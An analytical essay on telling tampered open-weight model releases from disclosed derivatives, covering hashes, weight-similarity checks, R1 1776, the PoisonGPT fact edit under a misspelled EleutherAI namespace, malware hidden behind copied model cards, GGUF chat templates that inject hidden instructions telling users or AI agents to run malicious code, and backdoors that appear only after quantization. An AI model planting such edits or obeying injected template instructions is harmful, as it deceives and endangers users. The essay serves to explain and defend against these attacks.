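# Tampered model releases and disclosed derivatives: how to tell them apart

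## Model releases, derivatives and what they say about themselves

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, whatever its licence permits. The parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved set of weights, published as one or more files. Developers put checkpoints on model hubs, sites that host and distribute models. The main hub, Hugging Face, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool for tracing which models descend from which.

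Anyone who downloads a checkpoint can change it and publish the result, often under a name close to the original's. Most of these releases are ordinary, such as a model adapted to legal text or shrunk to fit on a laptop. People call some of them tampered, meaning that they wrong those who rely on them, but disagree about what that wrong is.

### What a release contains, and how people make derivatives

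A model release is a folder of files. Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* lists 26 files in the folder for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The largest files hold copies of the weights in formats for different software. Among the smaller files, one records the architecture (how many layers the model has and what shape they are), several determine how the software splits text into the units the model reads, and another sets defaults for generating text. Someone can therefore change how a model behaves by editing a small text file, without changing the weights.

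A derivative is a model that starts from another model's weights and changes them. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) told the annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* that sharing an architecture or code does not make one model a derivative of another. OpenLLaMA, for example, has the same layer shapes as Meta's Llama but is not a derivative of it, because its makers trained it independently, without using Llama's weights.

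There are four common ways to make a derivative:

- Fine-tuning, as *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) defines it, continues the training of a single parent model on additional or specialized data.
- Direct weight editing changes chosen parameters by calculation, without a further training run.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model needs less memory.

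The base model is the one that supplies the starting weights, even if it is itself a derivative. A model's lineage is its whole sequence of ancestors. Long lineages are common enough to matter. In a sample of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, Longpre and colleagues found that 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation.

Many users also get their copy from someone other than the developer. Longpre and colleagues found that three organizations that mostly convert other people's models into handier formats (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22% of downloads in the year to August 2025. They counted only models less than a year old at the time of download. Users who get a model this way depend on what the intermediary has written about the files.

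### What the uploader asserts and what a reader can check

A release on Hugging Face comes with seven kinds of information, some much more useful than others.

- The namespace is the account or organization name before the slash, as in perplexity-ai/r1-1776. The hub enforces this one, since a person without write permission can only propose changes to a repository. It shows which account published the files. It does not show who is behind the account.
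- The model name is whatever the uploader types, though some licences have rules about it.
- The model card is the page that describes the model. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* asks for the intended uses, limitations, training details, datasets and test results, but Hugging Face's *Building a model card* tells publishers that they need not write a card at all. Everything on the card is the uploader's word. A reader can test parts of it, for instance by rerunning an evaluation.
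- The declared base model is an entry in the card's metadata, either one model's identifier or, for a merge, a list of them. The hub uses the entry to draw a "model tree" on the page. The tree looks like something the hub has verified, but the field behind it is optional and unverified, and more than half of repositories document no parentage.
- The licence is another metadata entry, which the uploader picks from a menu or writes in. A reader can compare it with the licence on the base model's page, and that comparison is how one notices a relabelled licence.
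- Notices include copyright lines and modification notices, which are statements that the distributor changed the files. Some licences require them. A reader can see whether a notice is there but not whether it is complete.
- A file hash is a short value computed from the file's contents, and anyone who has the file can compute it again.

In Longpre and colleagues' sample, 31.2% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented licence, and another 9.7% went to models whose licences include acceptable-use terms, which forbid certain uses.

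Readers can check the declared base model themselves, because a model's weights keep traces of its ancestry. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly, so a derivative's weights are usually very close to those of its base. Cosine similarity measures this closeness by treating each model's weights as a long list of numbers and comparing the directions of the two lists, with 1 meaning the same direction and around 0 meaning the models are unrelated. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool calculates it from a sample of weights, always taken from the same positions in each model. For a model with seven billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. A quantized copy of Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

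They also tried the tool on 15 published models whose makers had documented the parentage, comparing each with eight candidate bases. That gave 13 true parent–child pairs and 107 false ones. The tool ranked the right parent first in all 13 cases and raised no false alarms. The tool's own builders ran this small test, so the perfect score is weak evidence of the error rate across millions of repositories, but the test does show that someone with a laptop can run the check.

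Similarity between two models is symmetric, so it alone does not show which was derived from the other. *Witness Overlap* (2026) reports a method that does. In three model families, with every checkpoint quantized, the method correctly identified each family's original ancestor and the direction of all 37 parent–child links.

These checks have limits that matter for any accusation. Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's outputs, copies no weights, so comparing weights can't detect it. Closely related bases can be impossible to tell apart. For example, a fine-tune may match both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral 7B. A publisher can also try to disguise the weights to hide their ancestry, and researchers have defeated fingerprints that earlier work thought robust. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed detection, so their tool reports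 only that weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a given base. Even a confident result is only about which model the weights came from, and doesn't show what the publisher did to them.

### What a hash settles

Hugging Face hashes files with SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit value. Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview* describes this value as an identifier computed from the file's contents, so the file's name, the namespace and the model card do not affect it. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same value.

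A hash match therefore proves, for practical purposes, that two files are identical. If an unknown account re-uploads a developer's weights and the hash equals the one in the developer's own repository, the weights are an unaltered copy. If a reader instead compares the download with the hash displayed on the same page, a match shows only that the file downloaded correctly, because a publisher who alters the weights can post the hash of the altered version. A digital signature, which ties a file to the holder of a private key, would link the file to a particular publisher. A match also covers only one file, so the weights can be identical while the settings files next to them differ.

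A hash mismatch proves much less, because it shows only that the files differ somewhere, not how much or why. Converting a checkpoint to another format, quantizing it, fine-tuning it for a year on medical records and planting a hidden behaviour in it all change the hash. The quantized Mistral copy with a similarity of 0.998 to its parent has a different hash from that parent, just as an unrelated model would. Since every derivative has a different hash from its parent, treating a mismatch as a sign of tampering would mean condemning all of them, including the format conversions that a large share of users rely on.

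A release can have a matching hash and still be dishonest. Someone could upload another developer's weights unchanged and claim to have trained them, and the match would then be the evidence against the uploader.

### R1 1776, a disclosed derivative

DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out its working before it answers. It avoids topics that the Chinese government considers politically sensitive. In 2025 the American AI search company Perplexity released a version without that restriction and called it R1 1776, after the year of the Declaration of Independence.

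Perplexity published the model in its own namespace, under a new name that keeps "R1" and drops "DeepSeek". The model card, Perplexity's *R1 1776*, names DeepSeek-R1 in its first sentence and states that Perplexity trained it further to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship. The hub's model tree lists it as a fine-tune. Press coverage repeated these facts. For example, The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* introduced it as a modified version of DeepSeek's model, which is some evidence that the labelling worked.

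The card gives less detail on how Perplexity made the change, and it lists no training data. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a report from the education company DeepLearning.AI, supplies some of what is missing. Human experts identified around 300 topics censored in China, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to detect text about them. It used the classifier to collect 40,000 sensitive prompts, then fine-tuned the model on curated question-and-answer pairs. Perplexity released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to the report.

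Perplexity reports its own tests of R1 1776's behaviour. It collected more than 1,000 examples on sensitive subjects and had human annotators and language models judge how often the model evaded the question. It also ran mathematics and reasoning benchmarks, on which it says the model did about as well as the original. Readers could check these results by putting the same questions to both models, but few will, because R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each.

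Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) independently tested a smaller sibling, which Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* describes as a distilled version built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, they found that its 8-bit quantized version refused ten clusters of politically sensitive topics, none of which the unquantized version refused. The claim on the card was therefore false for the quantized version, though most people would call both versions the same model. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that publishers put quantized versions in a separate repository, link them to the base and document differences in performance. This case is a good reason to do so, and to include refusals among the differences.

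The model tree on R1 1776's page shows its own derivatives: 11 fine-tunes, 12 quantizations, a merge and an adapter (a small set of extra weights that loads on top of a model). Each publisher decides how much of Perplexity's account of R1 1776 to pass on.

### Four criteria for tampering

People who want to separate tampered releases from legitimate derivatives have four criteria to choose from:

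- False attribution: the release leads people to believe that someone made or approved it who did not.
- Concealed change: the publisher leaves out a modification that users would want to know about.
- Breach of terms: the publisher breaks the conditions on which the developer released the base model.
- Intent: the publisher means to deceive or harm the people who will use the model.

Judging the same release by false attribution, concealed change, breach of terms or intent can give different results because each depends on different facts. The first two both involve comparing the release's description with its files, but false attribution concerns who made the files, while concealed change concerns what was done to them. Breach of terms depends on an arrangement between the publisher and the developer that doesn't include the user. Intent depends on the publisher's state of mind, which hashes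 and weight comparisons cannot reveal.

False attribution and concealed changes can occur separately, as two variations on the R1 1776 case show. If someone copied Perplexity's files into a namespace that looks like DeepSeek's but kept an accurate description of the retraining, the attribution would be false but the change would be disclosed. Perplexity could also have released the model under its own name without mentioning the retraining, which would have concealed the change despite the accurate attribution. A permissive licence like MIT might well allow this, since it requires little more than keeping its notice with the files.

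A release can breach the base model's terms without misleading the people who download it. Suppose a publisher releases a safety-removed derivative, a model altered to refuse far fewer harmful requests, and labels it honestly, but the base model's terms forbid the alteration. The base model's developer has a complaint. The person who downloads the derivative got exactly what the label described, so it is hard to see how the release wronged them, though it may affect third parties.

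A Perplexity engineer confirmed to Rager and colleagues that the company's paid service had been running the quantized version, which refused much more than the version Perplexity had evaluated during development. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. Until then, customers were about as badly informed as if someone had hidden the difference from them, though nothing in the account suggests that anyone meant to. If tampering requires intent, this was a mistake, but if it only requires a concealed change, the answer depends on whether a publisher can conceal a change without knowing about it.

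## The view that false attribution makes a release tampered

On this view, a release is tampered if it gives people a false idea of who made or approved it, no matter how much the publisher changed the weights. By this standard, R1 1776 is not tampered, because Perplexity released it under its own name, and neither is any other derivative whose makers say they made it.

The case for this view starts with how little users can check for themselves. Nobody can predict how a model will behave by reading seven billion numbers. Testing helps, but it only shows how the model answers the questions testers thought to ask. Users can't reliably check how the model was made either, even if the developer publishes the training data and code. Huynh and Hardouin point out in *PoisonGPT*, a 2023 article for the security company Mithril Security, that randomness in the hardware and software makes it practically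 impossible to reproduce the same weights, and that repeating the training would often cost too much anyway.

So users rely on who published the model. An established developer has a track record, and it could lose customers or standing if a release turns out to be bad. Those are decent reasons to trust its releases, but they don't apply to a model falsely published under its name, which users trust anyway. This is true even when the weights are good, so a defender of the view can say that the wrong is done before anyone uses the model. Similarly, a counterfeit pill may contain the right dose, but the patient took it because of the manufacturer's name on the box.

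The view is also practical to apply. EleutherAI can say whether it published a model, and nobody has to decide how much change is too much or what whoever released the model intended.

### How easy it is to borrow a name

Hugging Face stops outsiders from uploading to a developer's namespace, but it does little to stop them from opening one with a similar name. According to *Practicalities of Malicious Models* (5stars217, 2024), anyone can use any email address to create an organization under any name that isn't taken. The author, a security researcher, calls confusion over organizations the most effective way they have found to put malicious models in front of people. In one version, engineers join what they think is their employer's organization and upload models to it, which gives the attacker read and write access to those models. Protect AI, a security company, found an organization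 called facebook-llama, after Meta's old name and its best-known model. Its repositories used several methods to run malicious code.

Even a correct name can mislead. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when the owner of a Hugging Face account deletes it, anyone can register its namespace again. A hospital's software might still refer to the old name and would then fetch whatever the new owner had put there. The namespace would correctly identify the account that published the files, but the hospital would be wrong about who controlled that account. So the view has to be about what users reasonably believe about the publisher, not just whether the name is correct.

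### PoisonGPT

Mithril Security's demonstration is the standard example of a model under a false name. It had four steps:

1. The researchers downloaded GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI.
2. They changed one fact in it. They used Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method that alters a chosen fact by adding a calculated correction to one of the model's weight matrices. The correction is "rank-one", meaning that a single column and a single row of numbers determine all of it. They gave the method a subject, "first man who landed on the moon", and a new answer, Yuri Gagarin.
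3. They ran the original and the edited model on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language. The two differed by 0.1% in accuracy.
4. They uploaded the edited model to a new organization called EleuterAI, which is EleutherAI without the "h". The model name was the same as the original's.

Asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Gagarin, and it answered another question correctly.

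The benchmark result is weaker evidence than it looks. Huynh and Hardouin give a figure only for ToxiGen, which doesn't ask about moon landings, so the small change in score is unsurprising. A single question about Neil Armstrong would have exposed the edit, but someone has to think of asking it, and the attribution view assumes that users can't think of every such question.

The demonstration also doesn't show that the false name fooled anyone. Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI 'Supply Chain' Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023) reported just over 40 downloads before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Huynh, then Mithril Security's chief executive, told Vice that those people probably knew about the edit and wanted to study it, and that it was highly unlikely anyone had dropped the "h" by accident. The company was also promoting a product for proving where models come from, and a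 Hugging Face spokesperson described its framing as an advertisement. PoisonGPT is good evidence that such a release is easy to make, but it reveals hardly anything about how often people fall for one.

Accounts of the page's warning differ. According to Vice, visitors were warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but the warning did not disclose the false answers. According to the page that remains at the address, Hugging Face's *Access to this model has been disabled*, the model is for testing only and some prompts "have been modified to generate false answers". That wording is undated, so the researchers may have added it after Vice looked.

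If Vice's account is right, the case is awkward for the attribution view. The namespace suggested that EleutherAI had made the model. The card corrected that impression but didn't tell readers that the model had been edited to give a wrong answer about the moon. If attribution is all that matters, the warning fixed the release for those readers, even though they were as exposed to the false answer as before. The later wording discloses the change but doesn't mention EleutherAI.

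Defenders can reply that a warning on the card only reaches people who open the page. Huynh and Hardouin's sample code loads the model by passing the repository's name to a library function, which fetches the files without displaying the card. A developer who copies that line from a tutorial, including the name's missing letter, never sees a warning. The name is the only attribution such users see, and a disclaimer elsewhere cannot correct it. This seems right for those users, but it does not apply to people who did read the card, and it is hard to argue that the name misled them.

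Huynh and Hardouin don't treat the false name as essential. They list impersonation as an optional step and say that defending against it isn't difficult, because it depends on the user making a typing error. They worry more about the edit, which no benchmark would reliably catch, whatever the model was called.

### Malware behind a copied model card

In 2026 a false attribution was the bait in an attack. In April, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that detects and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). An account named Open-OSS then published a repository with the same model name as OpenAI's genuine repository, *privacy-filter*. The security company HiddenLayer analysed the Open-OSS repository in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

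The attackers copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. They changed the instructions to tell users to download the whole repository and run start.bat on Windows or loader.py on other systems.

The script loader.py first ran a decoy with a dummy model, fake training output and made-up data. It then called a function named as if it verified the files' checksums. The function instead switched off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Further downloads followed, the last of which was a program that stole browser passwords and cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. The malware worked only on Windows. Because the command was stored on an outside site, the attackers could replace the malware without changing the repository or any of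 its file hashes.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated these numbers. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two patterns that look machine-generated, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. This is strong evidence that the likes were inflated, but only indirect evidence that the downloads were. HiddenLayer gives no count of infected machines, and the download figure is not a reliable substitute for one.

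All the harm came from the script next to the weights, so someone who checked only the weights for tampering would have missed the attack. Antipov (2026) reported in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security had found mass imitation of Qwen2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that one of the most popular fakes contained no neural network. Düzgün (2026) found in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that attackers can also hide malware inside the model files. The attribution view easily covers the empty fakes, and it also covers the scripts, since users ran the attackers' script because they thought it was OpenAI's.

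The same attack included a harder case for this view. HiddenLayer found six more repositories, all uploaded on 24 April 2026, with a nearly identical loader that fetched its command from the same address. They belonged to an account called anthfu, a name that doesn't resemble any well-known developer's. The model names did borrow from others, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but many honest copies and derivatives also keep the original's name. The attribution view therefore applies clearly to the Open-OSS repository and much less clearly to the anthfu ones, although a Windows user who ran either loader faced the same danger. A defender of the view can answer that the anthfu repositories were malware and that nobody needs a second reason to avoid them. That is fair, but it implies that the worst thing about the Open-OSS repository had little to do with whose name was on it.

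### Most imitated names are not shown to be malicious

Researchers at two Chinese universities measured name imitation across Hugging Face in 2025. They compared the names of 1,020,755 models with those of the 100 most downloaded, and the names of 219,812 datasets with those of the top 100 trending. They also looked for imitation among 127,011 organizations.

| | Names examined | Flagged as imitations | Result of a closer look |
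|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 1,020,755 | 1,574 | 10.4% had suspicious and harmful characteristics |
| Datasets | 219,812 | 625 | 42.2% showed signs of intentional impersonation, judging by a sample |
| Organizations | 127,011 | 302 | 4.8% showed explicit malicious intent |

For models, that comes to about one flagged name in 650, and about 164 suspicious models in all. The three percentages in the last column measure different things, so the 42.2% does not mean datasets are four times as dangerous as models. The model count leaves out imitations of anything below the top 100.

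About 1,400 flagged models therefore showed nothing suspicious beyond their names. A name can resemble a famous one for several ordinary reasons. The maker of a quantized copy usually keeps the original's name and adds a suffix so that people can find it. A faithful mirror has the same model name as the original and differs only in the namespace. Some names are generic, and two honest developers could both call a privacy filter *Privacy-filter*.

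People who look for imitation elsewhere have the same difficulty. *LLM App Squatting and Cloning* (2024) studied stores for apps built on language models and found 7,119 apps that shared a name with one of the top 1,000. It filtered out common names such as "Image Generator" unless there was some further sign of imitation. *TypoSmart* (2025) describes a detector for six software and model registries, including Hugging Face, with a low false-alarm rate as one of its main aims. Comparing names produces a list of candidates, but someone still has to find out why each name is similar.

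The figures don't prove the other 1,400 harmless either. A model edited as PoisonGPT was would look normal to almost any reviewer. A detector that compares spellings could well miss Open-OSS, because the name isn't a misspelling of "openai" and most of the impersonation was in the copied model card.

On the attribution view, a release with a similar name is falsely attributed only if people would take it for someone else's work. That depends on the model card, the account that published it and the hub's customs, as well as the name.

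### An unchanged copy under a false name

Suppose someone registers the name EleuterAI again and uploads GPT-J-6B exactly as EleutherAI published it. Every hash would match the original, and users would get the model they wanted. Under the attribution view, the release would still count as tampered.

A critic could say that this view misuses the word "tampered", since nobody has tampered with anything. The view argues that users need the publisher's identity because they cannot inspect the weights. The critic can reply that if the hash matches the one in EleutherAI's real repository, users no longer need to care who uploaded this copy.

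Defenders have two replies. The first is that hardly anyone compares hashes. Most people who download the copy rely on its name, which is false. They are safe by luck, like patients of an unqualified doctor who happens to prescribe the right drug.

The second reply is that the impostor can upload a faithful copy, wait until people's software depends on it, and then replace the weights. A library that loads a model by its repository name normally fetches the latest version unless the user has asked for a particular one, so it can load the new weights even if the hash matched a month earlier.

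The second reply is better, but it shows that the account is dangerous, not that today's copy is tampered. Any mirror can replace its files, including an honest one. Unlike an honest mirror, the impostor risks EleutherAI's reputation instead of its own. That is a good reason to remove the account, but it's less clear that it is a reason to call the files tampered. "Counterfeit" would probably fit them better.

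### A harmful model under its maker's own name

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher published GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the internet forum 4chan. He warned that "the model is quite vile" (quoted in Fortune, 2022). The model card, as quoted by The Gradient, mentioned hate speech, racism and sexism and strongly advised against real-world use without strict limits. Hugging Face restricted access to the model and soon afterwards disabled it.

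Under the attribution view, GPT-4chan was not a tampered release. This seems correct, because nobody who downloaded it mistook it for something else. A hub may still have good reasons to remove a vile model that was not tampered with.

Mithril Security created a much harder test of this view, apparently by accident. After Hugging Face disabled the EleuterAI repository, Huynh and Hardouin told readers who wanted to try the model to load it from the company's own namespace instead. Mithril Security's *gpt-j-6B* (2023) was uploaded on 2 July 2023, according to its upload history. If it holds the same weights, as their instruction implies, it gives the same false answer about the moon. Its file list shows the weights and a few settings files but no model card, and the repository was still up more than two years later.

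Here the attribution is true, because the account belongs to the company that edited the model. But the repository has the same model name as EleutherAI's original and no model card to disclose the edit, so a user who finds it through a search would reasonably expect the ordinary GPT-J-6B. That user is worse informed than a careful visitor to the disabled page was, yet under the attribution view this release is not tampered.

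One reply is that with an honest namespace, users at least know whom to look up, and anyone who looks up Mithril Security will soon find PoisonGPT. This works for a company with a public record, but users would learn nothing from the name of an account like anthfu, even if it were genuine. A well-established identity is not a guarantee either. In the 2024 xz Utils backdoor, the attacker was one of the project's maintainers. Defenders can accept all this, because they claim only that users have to rely on identity, not that doing so always works.

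Another reply is that the attribution was false. By publishing the model as "gpt-j-6B" without comment, Mithril Security presented its own edited weights as EleutherAI's work. This reply counts the release as tampered, which is intuitively right. But on this reading, anyone who changes a known model and conceals the change has falsely attributed the result to the original developer, so the concealment is what makes the release tampered.

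## The view that concealed change makes a release tampered

The concealment view holds that a release is tampered when its publisher knows of a change in behaviour that users would want to know about and doesn't disclose it. If concealment is what makes Mithril Security's unlabelled copy of GPT-J-6B a tampered release, the name on a release matters only when it hides something.

The argument for this view is that people who download a derivative depend on its publisher to tell them how it differs from the original. Someone who downloads a fine-tune of Mistral 7B knows very little about it directly. They have probably read reviews of Mistral 7B, seen its benchmark scores and perhaps used it, and they assume that most of what they learned carries over. If the publisher knows that the fine-tune behaves differently in some way and doesn't disclose it, users go on relying on test results that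 don't apply to the model they have.

The publisher can also supply this information more easily than anyone else. Adding one sentence to a model card takes a minute, while a user who tests for the change has to guess where to look.

The view gives roughly the right answers in the cases that were difficult for the attribution view. Mithril Security's repository was honestly attributed, but the company knew about the false answer and didn't disclose it on the page, so the release was tampered. R1 1776 changed far more of its base model's behaviour but was not tampered, because Perplexity announced the change.

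### Silence, vague labels, falsehoods and half-truths

Publishers can withhold a change in several ways. Suppose someone fine-tunes a general model on medical text, tests the result and finds that it now recommends a dangerous dose of one common drug. They could release it with any of these:

- Silence: there is no model card, or the card doesn't discuss how the model behaves.
- A vague label: the publisher calls the model "experimental", so readers know to be careful but have no idea of what.
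- A false statement: the card claims that the model's dosing answers are as accurate as the base model's.
- A partial disclosure: the card correctly describes the training data and a better score on a medical exam, and leaves out the drug.

Users know equally little about the drug in all four cases, but some have more warning. A careful hospital would probably notice an empty model card and reject the model. A long, accurate card with one omission is harder to guard against, because readers take the detail as a sign that the publisher has told them everything. A partial disclosure can therefore mislead people more than silence does.

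How much people can learn from a vague label depends on what they have come to expect from it. The most important examples are "uncensored" and "abliterated". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with these tags or the tag "heretic" in July, and explains that the terms mean someone has removed the model's safety filters and guardrails. Readers who see the label therefore know to expect fewer refusals, but not which refusals are gone or whether the model got worse at anything else. The label also lets users attribute any odd behaviour to the uncensoring.

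A release can make a false statement through the files it displays as well as through its written description. Many models come with a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Pillar Security (2025), a company that sells AI security, found that an attacker can get a hub's page to display a clean template while the file people download contains a malicious one, so people who check the page are misled. In June 2025, Pillar reported this to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models on personal computers. Pillar says neither company treated this as a vulnerability in its platform, and both left it to users to vet the models they download.

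A publisher can also have good reasons to hold something back. Some developers train a model to give a fixed response to a secret prompt, a fingerprint that lets them prove a copy is theirs. Publishing the prompt would defeat the purpose, but the developer can still disclose that the model has a fingerprint and that it affects nothing else, which is all that most users need. The view requires publishers to disclose how a change affects users, but they can keep private how they made the change. The R1 1776 card therefore meets the requirement even though it lists no training data, because its readers know how the model's behaviour was supposed to change, even if they couldn't reproduce the change.

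### "Uncensored" models that carried something else

On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, a security researcher who runs the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that 226,310 of these held models in GGUF, a format that packs the weights and settings into one file for use on ordinary computers. Düzgün found five malicious repositories, all in GGUF. The account Mir2k had published two, and the account timdedid had published the other three. All five had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names.

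In each of them, the chat template added hidden instructions to the conversation to get the user or an AI agent to run malicious code. These instructions were outside the weights, as was the Windows trojan that Mir2k had attached to the end of both its files.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, when all of them were still online. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) breaks this down into 1,488 and 458 for the Mir2k models and 482 for the other three together. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, 黃's article for the Hong Kong news site HK01, puts the count at 2,807 by the time Hugging Face had removed them all on 29 November. So 379 downloads came after Düzgün's count, although some may have been by researchers who wanted a sample.

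KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that all five Hugging Face repositories were disabled, but found a model from timdedid still available on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had 173 downloads. The SHA-256 hash of its model file matched one that Düzgün had published for a malicious file, so KIberblick could identify it without downloading it.

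Düzgün's headline describes the download count as "2400+ victims", which the evidence doesn't support. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges, and nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected. Loading one of the Mir2k files didn't start the trojan. Someone also had to run the command that the model printed.

The scan also can't show how common concealed changes are. It found five repositories out of 3.27 million, about one in 655,000, but Düzgün was looking for suspicious templates and for stray data after the weights, probably the kind of concealment that is easiest to scan for. A model with one false fact edited into its weights, like PoisonGPT, would have passed.

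The "uncensored" labels on these models may well have been true. If the weights had really been altered to refuse less, the publishers had made a partial disclosure. Nobody would accept that as a defence, because an accurate label for one change doesn't excuse silence about another, and this counts in favour of the concealment view. The attribution view has more trouble with these models, because Mir2k and timdedid didn't name their accounts after any well-known developer.

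The case doesn't justify treating every uncensored model as malware. Even if all five had been among the 6,500 that Stokel-Walker mentions, they would have made up less than one in a thousand. KIberblick seems right that the label doesn't make a model harmful, but that people who use an uncensored model have to trust whoever modified it as well as the original developer.

The case does show that "change" has to cover the whole release, because a publisher could truthfully say that the weights in a release like this were exactly as the developer left them. Düzgün points out that the problem extends beyond GGUF, since other formats keep the chat template in a separate file next to the weights, where an attacker can alter it in the same way.

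### No publisher can list every change

The obvious objection to this view is that no publisher could disclose every change. Fine-tuning can alter billions of parameters, and any of those changes might affect the answer to some prompt. If publishers had to list every resulting difference, every derivative would count as tampered.

The definition partly answers this objection, since publishers can withhold only what they know. But a conscientious publisher who runs a large test on a derivative and its base will find hundreds of questions that the two answer differently. A list of them all would be useless to most readers, and an important change could easily get lost in it, so the publisher needs some way to tell which changes matter.

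The amount of change in the weights is a bad guide to whether a release has been tampered with. Quantization changes nearly every number in the file and usually leaves the model usable in much the same way, while the PoisonGPT edit changed very few of the numbers.

Many people would look at benchmark scores instead, and some arithmetic shows why that doesn't work. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and an edit to one fact affects the answers to 5 of them. The model's accuracy moves by at most

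5 / 10,000 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percentage points,

and by less if the model was already getting some of the five wrong.

Now compare this with sampling error. The 10,000 questions are a sample of all the questions that the test could have contained, and a different sample would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is. For an accuracy of p on n questions, it is

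√(p(1 − p) / n).

With p = 0.5 and n = 10,000, the standard error is √(0.25 / 10,000) = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. The edit's largest possible effect is a tenth of that, or 0.05 points. Two people testing the original and edited models on separate random samples would each need about eight million questions for a difference of 0.05 points to be twice its standard error.

A better way to compare two models is to give both the same 10,000 questions, so that the luck of the draw affects both scores equally and mostly cancels out. Someone who switches off the randomness in text generation and compares the answers one by one will find exactly the five that changed. This makes the edit much easier to detect, as long as the test happens to include questions on the edited fact. But the average score is still a poor measure of what matters.

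Suppose a quantized copy of the same model answers 300 of the questions differently, with 150 going from right to wrong and 150 from wrong to right. Its score stays the same, so by that measure it has changed less than the edited model, even though sixty times as many of its answers changed. Neither the score nor the number of changed answers shows that the edit is the change users would want to know about.

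The edit differs from quantization because no ordinary description of the model would lead anyone to expect it. The 300 changes from quantization would probably be scattered across subjects, mostly on questions where the model was already close to undecided. People who download a quantized copy have accepted a few such changes in return for a smaller file, so the word "quantized" is already a reasonable disclosure. The five changes from the edit all concern the same fact and produce the same wrong answer.

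This suggests a rule that publishers could follow. They describe what they did to the model, then add any effects they know of that readers would care about but wouldn't expect from the description. For a quantized model, the description is usually enough, but someone who fine-tunes a model on medical text and finds the drug error would also have to report the error.

It is still unclear whose expectations count. A model fine-tuned for legal work might lose most of its base model's Welsh, which would matter a great deal to a solicitor in Cardiff but to almost nobody else. Publishers can't anticipate every use, so the fairest standard probably covers changes that affect the uses the model card invites and changes that could seriously harm users. Some cases will still be borderline, but they are less of a problem than they look because a publisher who knows about the lost Welsh can mention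 it in half a line.

The rule also relies on "quantized" meaning ordinary quantization, and an attacker can exploit this. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues trained models that look harmless at full precision and misbehave once someone quantizes them. Many slightly different sets of weights round to the same quantized model, so an attacker can train in the bad behaviour and then adjust the full-precision weights to hide it without changing the quantized version. They tested this on three language models and nine GGUF quantization types. The reported differences between the full-precision and quantized versions were 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting chosen content and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. This was a laboratory demonstration, but anyone who downloaded the quantized version of such a model would get bad behaviour that they wouldn't expect from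 the word "quantized".

### What the publisher knew or should have measured

A quantization attack is awkward for the concealment view, because the person who knows about the bad behaviour may not be the person who publishes it. The attacker uploads a full-precision model that behaves just as its card describes. A volunteer then quantizes it in good faith and uploads the quantized model, which writes insecure code. On a strict reading of the view, neither release counts as tampered, because the attacker's model matches its card and the volunteer isn't withholding anything.

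An ordinary copy raises the same difficulty. If a hobbyist had innocently re-uploaded one of the Mir2k files to another hub, the two files would have been identical, and it would be very odd to say that one release was tampered and the other wasn't.

Defenders of this view can fix the problem by looking at whoever made the change instead of whoever published the latest copy. The attacker knew what would happen after quantization and Mir2k knew about the trojan, so both releases are tampered, even though the volunteer and the hobbyist who published them did nothing dishonest. This seems like the right result. "Tampered" then describes the release, and whether to blame the uploader is a separate question.

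The difficulty is greater when nobody knew about the change. Further training can weaken a model's safety training without anyone meaning it to, and the publisher may never find out. If only known changes count, a publisher is better off not testing. Suppose two people make the same medical fine-tune. One tests it, discovers the drug error and says nothing, while the other doesn't bother to test. Under this view, only the first person's release is tampered, even though users of both face the same danger.

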